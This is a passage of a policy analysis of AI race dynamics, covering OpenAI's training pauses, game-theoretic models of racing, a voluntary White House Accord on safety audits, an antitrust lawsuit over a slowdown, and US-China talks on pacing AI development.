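The pauses show that rivalry does not force a developer to train at full speed all the time. OpenAI stopped twice without an agreement or knowing that its competitors would stop. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused training on new models after incidents of its own, though it had largely restarted by September.

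But pausing for two weeks and then 11 days barely lowers a developer's chance of winning, even in a fierce race. In Gan's model, each of three evenly matched developers has a 33% chance of winning the prize. Arriving 25 days late lowers that to 32%, while arriving a year late lowers it to 17%. A developer that cared mainly about winning could therefore still pause as OpenAI did, especially if the pauses prevented another break-in that might lead to lawsuits or new laws. The pauses are evidence against an extreme view of rivalry, but they don't show that rivalry is weak.

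OpenAI also kept releasing models. It launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, about two weeks after announcing the first pause. A few days later, Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI resumed each time because its safeguards were ready or because it feared falling behind. A better test would be a safety problem that took six months to fix while competitors kept releasing models. If OpenAI stayed paused until the problem was fixed, its fear of rivals would be much weaker than its staff and executives say, but if it restarted sooner, they would probably be right.

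### The White House Accord

On September 29, two days before OpenAI's second pause ended, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Gan, each company promises to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

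The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties and puts no limit on the speed of development. In Gan's model, it would not slow the race, because each developer gains as much from hurrying as before. It could still make development safer. If every developer raised the share of compute it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. The developers would give up some of the extra safety to go faster, raising capability research from 50% of compute to 75%.

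Fudenberg and Koh's models give more reason for hope. Companies that want to slow down together need to know quickly what their rivals are doing, and auditors could tell them by reporting how much compute each company was using for training. But the Accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so a rival might learn very little.

The government has since set deadlines. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), the companies agreed to form their safety teams and hire auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. How they carry this out will show whether they keep a shared promise that requires relatively little sacrifice, far less than a promise to slow down would.

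### The antitrust problem

Antitrust law may prevent even companies that trust one another from agreeing to slow down. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one.

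The complaint makes some economic sense, because the ban that helps both firms in the two-firm game also denies customers the improved products. Companies could use the same agreement to avoid a disaster or to save money at their customers' expense, and a court might find it hard to tell which they intended. Public statements that each company would slow down if the others did are weaker than a contract, and the subscribers would have to show that these statements amounted to an agreement.

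Gan suggests separating limits on research from agreements about prices or output, though he does not claim that exempting research limits would be harmless. Under a common rule limiting research, developers would move compute from research to serving customers, who might get more of today's AI but wait longer for better models. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the experts who answered a question about a formal exemption opposed it, but they welcomed guidance from regulators.

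A legal limit would avoid much of the antitrust difficulty, because a company can obey it without agreeing on anything with its rivals. This is one reason "Pacing the Frontier" addresses the government. Companies can also use antitrust law as a convenient excuse, calling for a slowdown in public while saying that antitrust law prevents them from starting one.

### An agreement with China

Bessent's objection would still apply to a law that covered only American developers. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, he treats China as a rival that will never stop. If there is almost no chance that China would respond to restraint, their model of distrust supports his objection. But he gave no evidence for that prediction, and China's public plans are much more about using AI in the economy than about winning a race to AGI.

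The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, argues that the American and Chinese governments could discuss the pace of AI development without trusting each other. An AI that nobody could control might threaten the Chinese Communist Party's rule, so the party has a selfish reason to prevent one. The center suggests that Beijing may worry most about an American developer releasing a dangerous model under pressure from competitors and investors.

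Before the governments met in September, Chinese state television published two conditions for talks. The United States should separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and it should first prove that any rules would apply equally to its own companies. The think tank thought the first condition could be a basis for discussion and that the United States had already gone a long way towards meeting the second. An American official could instead read the conditions as a way to delay talks or to make the United States limit itself first.

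Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

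An alert system could help build trust and would let each government learn about the other's accidents sooner. But a country that slowed down would need to know whether its rival had slowed down too, and satellites can't show whether a data centre is training a more powerful model or serving customers.
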